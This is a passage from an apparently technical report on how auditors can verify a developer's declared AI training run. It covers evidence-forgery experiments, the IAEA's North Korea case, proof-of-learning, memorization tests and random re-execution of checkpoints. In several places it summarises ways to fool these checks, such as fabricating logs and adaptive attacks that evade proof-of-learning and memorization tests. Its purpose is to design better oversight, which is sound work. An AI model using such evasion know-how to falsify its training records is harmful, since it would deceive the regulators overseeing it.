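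| Add evidence to a disk, using only a program | 6 students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Add evidence to memory | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add evidence to memory | 5 conference teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove evidence from a disk | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Remove evidence from a disk, with clearer instructions | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Remove evidence from a disk | 14 conference teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

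Overall, analysts caught 83% of the forgeries that added evidence and 69% of those that removed it. These percentages are rough because several teams examined the same forgeries. Schneider and colleagues also warn that the removal data are noisy, because students interpreted the first task differently and some conference teams guessed under time pressure. In the last experiment, the teams called 63% of forgeries fake, but also 36% of the originals, so their verdicts weren't very informative.

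Schneider and colleagues suggest that forgery is so difficult because of metadata, such as timestamps and references between files. Each correction can create another inconsistency, and they think a perfect forgery might even be impossible when metadata is involved. Training records contain a lot of metadata, including step counters, file dates, job numbers and the identifiers that link a checkpoint to its log.

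#### Why the students found it hard

In *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering*, Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025) studied how forgers make decisions. Ten students had two weeks to reverse the apparent order of two events, opening an email and downloading some pictures, on a running Windows computer. The study didn't measure how many forgeries an analyst would catch.

All ten students kept one event fixed and tried to move the other in time. They started with the most obvious records, and only a few went on to the deeper ones kept by the operating system. Their tampering also left new traces, which some of them tried to remove. One student didn't attempt this because it would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), the extended version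 of the study, quotes another student who called the process a "chain of issues".

Three students decided against altering the email because the mail server might still have a true copy. One of them had planned to alter it because that involved fewer files, but then considered the server. This is good evidence for the value of records held elsewhere, although it comes from very few people.

### Would a well-funded developer do better?

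A large company could probably forge records more successfully than the students did, so an auditor shouldn't apply the students' failure rates to one. The students spent about 9 hours on an average disk forgery and 15 on a memory forgery, while five engineers working for a month would have around 800 hours. The engineers might also have built the logging system and would know which records exist, whereas many of the students were learning about their systems as they worked. Hösch makes a similar point about secret services, which have the people, experience and money that students lack.

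The benefit of extra effort is less clear. In the disk experiment, forgeries that took longer to make also took longer to detect, but the memory experiment showed the opposite trend. However, the two students whose memory forgeries fooled their classmates had spent more time on them than the other students had on theirs.

An auditor who expects nearly all developers to be honest may also stop looking sooner than the student analysts did. The students knew that about half the samples were fake, so they had good reason to keep looking.

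Other differences favor the auditor. Each student could alter everything on a single disk or memory copy, while a developer may have to make its account match a provider's bill and weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Everyone who worked on the run would also have to stay silent about a large forgery. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the internal records, which a capable company might forge much better than the students did.

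#### Does AI make falsification cheaper?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure this. The closest evidence is a detail in the timestamp study. Some students with little knowledge of Windows prepared by reading, running tests and asking an AI system questions, and most of the beginners caught up with their better-informed classmates. The study didn't separate the effect of AI from that of the other preparation.

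Even so, forgers may not remain short of time and knowledge. Comparing hundreds of files for contradictions is tedious for people but well suited to AI agents. Auditors could use the same agents, so the net effect on internal records is uncertain. (Fabricated training statistics are a separate problem that calls for re-execution.) But AI assistance doesn't let a developer alter the invoices held by its cloud provider or a checksum that an auditor received months ago.

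### The plutonium samples from North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have already exposed a false history with a record that the declaring country hadn't written. In May 1992, North Korea gave an initial report on its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

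Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. The mix of isotopes in these materials depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and when the separation took place, so it provides some evidence of their history that doesn't depend on the paperwork. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies among the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel began to emerge in July 1992.

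In a briefing to the UN Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared North Korea's plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". Its analyses suggested several operations instead of one. The IAEA also stressed that errors in reports like North Korea's are common and that closer investigation usually resolves them. It had resolved some minor inconsistencies in this case, but the major ones remained after months of questions.

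Inspectors couldn't tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so they wanted to look for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Training has a similar imbalance, because the example model's weights fit on a 16 GB memory stick, but the hidden 50,000 steps occupy 256 GPUs for a day.

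Unlike North Korea, which couldn't choose the isotopes in its waste, a developer can alter any copy of the weights it still holds. The nearest equivalents to the waste samples are copies of the weights that other people already have and measurements that outsiders made during the run.

North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, saying they were military. Satellite pictures indicated that a building at one site had a lower storey, which inspectors hadn't seen on an earlier visit. In April 1993, the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance. The board based its finding on the refusal of access, because the samples had shown that the declaration was inconsistent but not by how much.

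## What does re-running part of the training add?

Records can agree with one another and still describe training that never happened. Re-running part of the training checks them against an actual computation. In the example run, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 100,000, trains it for 1,000 steps on the declared data with the declared settings, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint from step 101,000.

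Re-running one interval takes about 124 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the run. At the same efficiency, a single eight-GPU server would need about 15 hours.

The auditor needs a complete checkpoint to start from, not just the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) study fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) in *ReplayAudit* and warn that a re-run can diverge from the original if any of the other saved state is missing.

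### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

The idea comes partly from disputes over ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove who trained it. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples in each batch, a hash of the data, and the settings. A verifier first checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test can show whether they look random. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.

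The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, re-runs the intervals where they moved most. Updates from honest training tend to be small, so shortcuts are more likely to appear in those intervals. The re-run weights only have to be within a set distance of the recorded ones, because different hardware gives slightly different results.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that later work showed a forger could pass this check with less computing than honest training needs.

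Shavit adapted the idea to regulation. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. Detecting a prohibited run is harder than proving who owns a model, because a thief wants to avoid the cost of training, while a company hiding a run has already trained the model and may be willing to spend even more to disguise it.

Shavit suggests two safeguards. The developer should generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that it can't pass off an already trained model as a fresh start. It should also commit to the settings and data before training, when it doesn't yet know what weights a false account would have to explain. Shavit leaves the design of a reliable test as an open problem.

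Choi and colleagues split that problem into two parts. A transcript is faithful if the declared data and settings produce the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the developer can't find other data that would lead to the same model. To help ensure uniqueness, they calculate the random seed from the dataset. Changing a single character changes the starting weights and the whole order of the data, so the developer can't arrange the data to steer the model towards a chosen result.

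### Does a checkpoint remember its latest data?

Re-running every interval would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a cheaper test. Models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. The test measures this as:

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

If the loss is 2.50 on unseen text and 2.47 on the data from the latest interval, the score is the difference, 0.03. In experiments with GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the average score for each batch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then fell. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

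The auditor needs only about 1% of the data, or 10,240 sequences per interval in the example run. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. That would be about 400 GPU-hours for all the intervals, roughly as much as re-running three of them.

Made-up checkpoints lacked the expected peaks. When the researchers joined two different runs, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join. The test could even distinguish intervals in which the model trained on all the declared data from those in which it skipped 5%.

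The memorization test can't detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't have the undeclared text to test. Re-execution can, because training on that data changes the weights. The memorization test can also be deliberately evaded. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried an attack designed with knowledge of the checks, and it got past both this test and the original proof-of-learning in at least one setting each.

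### How many segments should the auditor re-run?

Nguyen and colleagues tested random re-execution on three types of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle collisions, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. Across the main experiment and two controls, they carried out 2,700 training runs for a verifier to judge. Some were honest, while others had corrupted gradients, corrupted training data or fabricated stretches.

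The verifier first trained a reference model to learn what normal gradient and weight statistics look like. This didn't help it detect fabricated runs. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the statistical detectors ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One detector did better on runs with corrupted data, ranking them as more suspicious than honest runs at least 98% of the time on two of the networks. The detectors failed on fabricated runs because the false records contained statistics taken from genuine training. This is good evidence that an auditor can't rely on the log alone, however sophisticated the analysis.

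Re-execution worked much better. Suppose a share s of the run is fabricated and the verifier re-runs k segments, chosen at random after the developer has committed to the whole record. As with random checks of network traffic, the chance of missing every false part is about (1 − s)^k. Nguyen and colleagues used ten segments of 50 steps each:

| Share fabricated | Predicted to pass with 10 segments | Measured with 10 segments | Predicted to pass with 29 segments |
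|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | Almost none |

The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those, the verifier's random selection missed every fabricated segment. In the other, the verifier re-ran a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine, and the error fell within the tolerance.

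To catch at least 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, the verifier needs to re-run 29 segments, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. In the example run, 29 segments of 1,000 steps would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 12% of the original training.

The number of segments the auditor needs to re-run depends on the share fabricated, not on the length of the run, so re-running shorter segments takes less compute. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the auditor could re-run 29 segments in about 360 GPU-hours, but the developer would have to store 210 TB of checkpoints instead of 21 TB. In the SciCheck design, the developer can deposit a hash of each batch of checkpoints and delete those that the verifier doesn't select. But if the verifier selects a fixed number of segments and reveals its choices during the run, the developer can tell when the checks are over. The verifier can avoid this by deciding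 independently for each segment whether to check it.

Random checks are unlikely to find a small change. If only one of the example run's 250 intervals is false, 29 checks have a 12% chance of including it.

#### The limits of the experiment

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time went to the verifier's reference run, while re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Since re-execution alone was about as accurate as the full system, an auditor could drop the statistical detectors. The auditor would still need some honest training to set the tolerance, though not necessarily a whole run.

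The example model has 14,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only one kind of fabrication, and no forger tried to adapt to the check. The pass rates may therefore be too optimistic for a determined developer.

The procedure also has a gap, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Each segment could be genuine even if the segments came from different runs. The auditor therefore has to confirm that every segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the released model. The auditor can check every join because this only requires comparing hashes.

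### Using the records to choose

An auditor can also use the other records to choose which steps to check. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their logged losses and weight updates are, then check the most unusual steps and a random sample of the rest.

In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps where the researchers had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where they had skipped an update. The researchers also timed audits of a smaller model, comparing guided selection with purely random selection. Each method used enough checks to have at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. Guided selection cut the median time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change, but took 38% longer than random selection when skipped updates didn't stand out.

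Those savings would probably be smaller in a real audit, because the researchers knew which steps had been altered and used this to decide how many checks to make. The approach still makes sense for the example run, where the auditor could re-run intervals with a jump in the weights, a disputed restart or unexplained GPU-hours, plus a random selection that the developer can't predict.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

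Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs divide each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU divide it differently. Memory delays can also change the order of the additions. These differences grow over many training steps.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removed hardware-caused differences for small models. The trainer calculates at higher precision, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. The auditor copies those rounding choices when re-running the training. Three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights this way for an image model of 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model of 117 million. Exact matches let the auditor compare short hashes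 instead of whole checkpoints.

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method, and the rounding records took about 20 MB for each GPT-2 step of 512 tokens. If storage grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a step with the example run's 4.2 million tokens would need about 160 GB, nearly twice the size of a full checkpoint, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues left training spread across many machines to future work.

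Exact repetition is possible with larger models under controlled conditions. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This is encouraging for audits of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that full training on 256 GPUs would repeat exactly.

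The alternative is to allow a tolerance, which can be hard to set. On the cat-and-dog network, Nguyen and colleagues' tolerances ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. At 84%, a re-run could end up far from the recorded weights and still pass.

Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights, because the optimizer can shrink the signs of tampering before they reach the weights. They set the check's tolerance by repeating honest training on different GPUs to measure how much the gradients normally vary. Across language, image and diffusion models, honest training failed the check less than 0.5% of the time when the settings stayed fixed, and at most 1.1% of the time when they reused a tolerance with other data, settings or GPUs. The method detected all the attacks they tried and added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the initial calibration.

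If each honestly reported interval had a 0.5% chance of failing, an auditor who re-ran 29 of them would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Before accusing the developer, the auditor should repeat any failed interval on the original type of GPU and, if possible, the original number of GPUs.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that a different hash after ordinary re-execution proves nothing, and that statistical comparisons don't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

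### Confidential code and data

The auditor also needs the developer's training data, code and weights, which may be among its most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later, it loads the real files onto the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, re-runs the selected intervals and reports whether they passed.

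*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes re-running a few layers of the model over a few steps in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to resist tampering even by the machine's owner. Pieces this small can fit within the hardware's limits.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to share the secrets at all, but proving a whole training run is still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 250,000 steps would take more than ten years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs only 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters because it leaves out the training history. It proves how the final model performs on text chosen by the auditor, so it can't show whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

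Access to the code also matters because, as Baker and colleagues warn, a program could reproduce the declared checkpoints without doing ordinary training. They suggest requiring separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the weight update, so that the auditor can replace the developer's gradient function with a trusted one and check whether the results agree.

### Reinforcement learning

Re-execution is much harder when the model generates its own training data. The developer can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet. Choi and colleagues' method can handle datasets that arrive one after another, but only if each is large and complete before training on it begins.

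An auditor may be unable to repeat an update because the training data no longer exists. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard the model's attempts after each round of updates and keep only the weights.

If the developer keeps the attempts and their scores, the auditor can re-run the updates. But this checks only a small part of the work, because generating attempts usually takes most of the time. To check the generation, the auditor would also need the random seeds and the same generation software. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that methods for speeding up generation can change what the model produces. The auditor may also need several checkpoints to reproduce a single attempt, because in the system that *RollVerify* (2026) describes, successive versions of the model can each generate part of it.

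The regulator's example is easier because the developer declared only pretraining. If re-running an interval closely reproduces the original result, little undeclared reinforcement learning could have taken place in it. If it doesn't, the auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was reinforcement learning, extra text or a hardware fault.

### Records that strengthen re-execution

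Baker and colleagues list constraints that would make it harder to construct a false transcript that passes re-execution. Many depend on the records that an auditor would already be comparing:

| Constraint | Useful records | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order are random | Seed and data hash, deposited before training | Choosing them to suit a false account |
| Little computing is unaccounted for | Scheduler record, machine inventory, power readings | Training a second set of checkpoints as cover |
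| Results existed at particular times | Storage logs, checksums sent during the run | Replacing checkpoints later |
| The optimizer's state also repeats | Full checkpoints | Supplying convincing weights alone |
| The weights don't jump | Every checkpoint | Joining two runs |
| Each checkpoint remembers its latest data | Checkpoints and a sample of the data | Inventing the checkpoints in between |
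| Performance improves as expected | Checkpoints, loss curves from comparable models | Overstating the amount of training |

Random data order is the least useful of these for reinforcement learning, for the reason above. The limit on computing may be the most valuable, because it addresses Shavit's worry about a developer willing to pay for a forgery. The 7,500 unexplained GPU-hours in the example would be enough to retrain about 60 of the 250 intervals. If the developer can account for those hours, it has much less capacity to produce a false history.

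Baker and colleagues don't know which constraints would be sufficient, and few experiments have tested them. Nobody has proved that a transcript satisfying all the constraints must be genuine.

Re-execution can also help explain a surplus of GPU-hours. The example's scheduler record fitted either 150 hours of slow pretraining or 121 hours of faster pretraining followed by other work. If the auditor runs the saved code on 32 similar nodes, each step should take about 2.16 seconds if the slow explanation is right and 1.74 seconds if the faster one is. A few hundred steps would be enough to tell the difference and would use roughly 40 to 50 GPU-hours. The developer could still blame a temporary fault, but other records from the original run would have to confirm it.

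Koopmanschap and Barten classify re-running as a way to catch false declarations after the fact, and find it in three of the eight enforcement proposals they compare. Re-running can't detect a separate run that the developer never declared, because the auditor has no checkpoint to start from.
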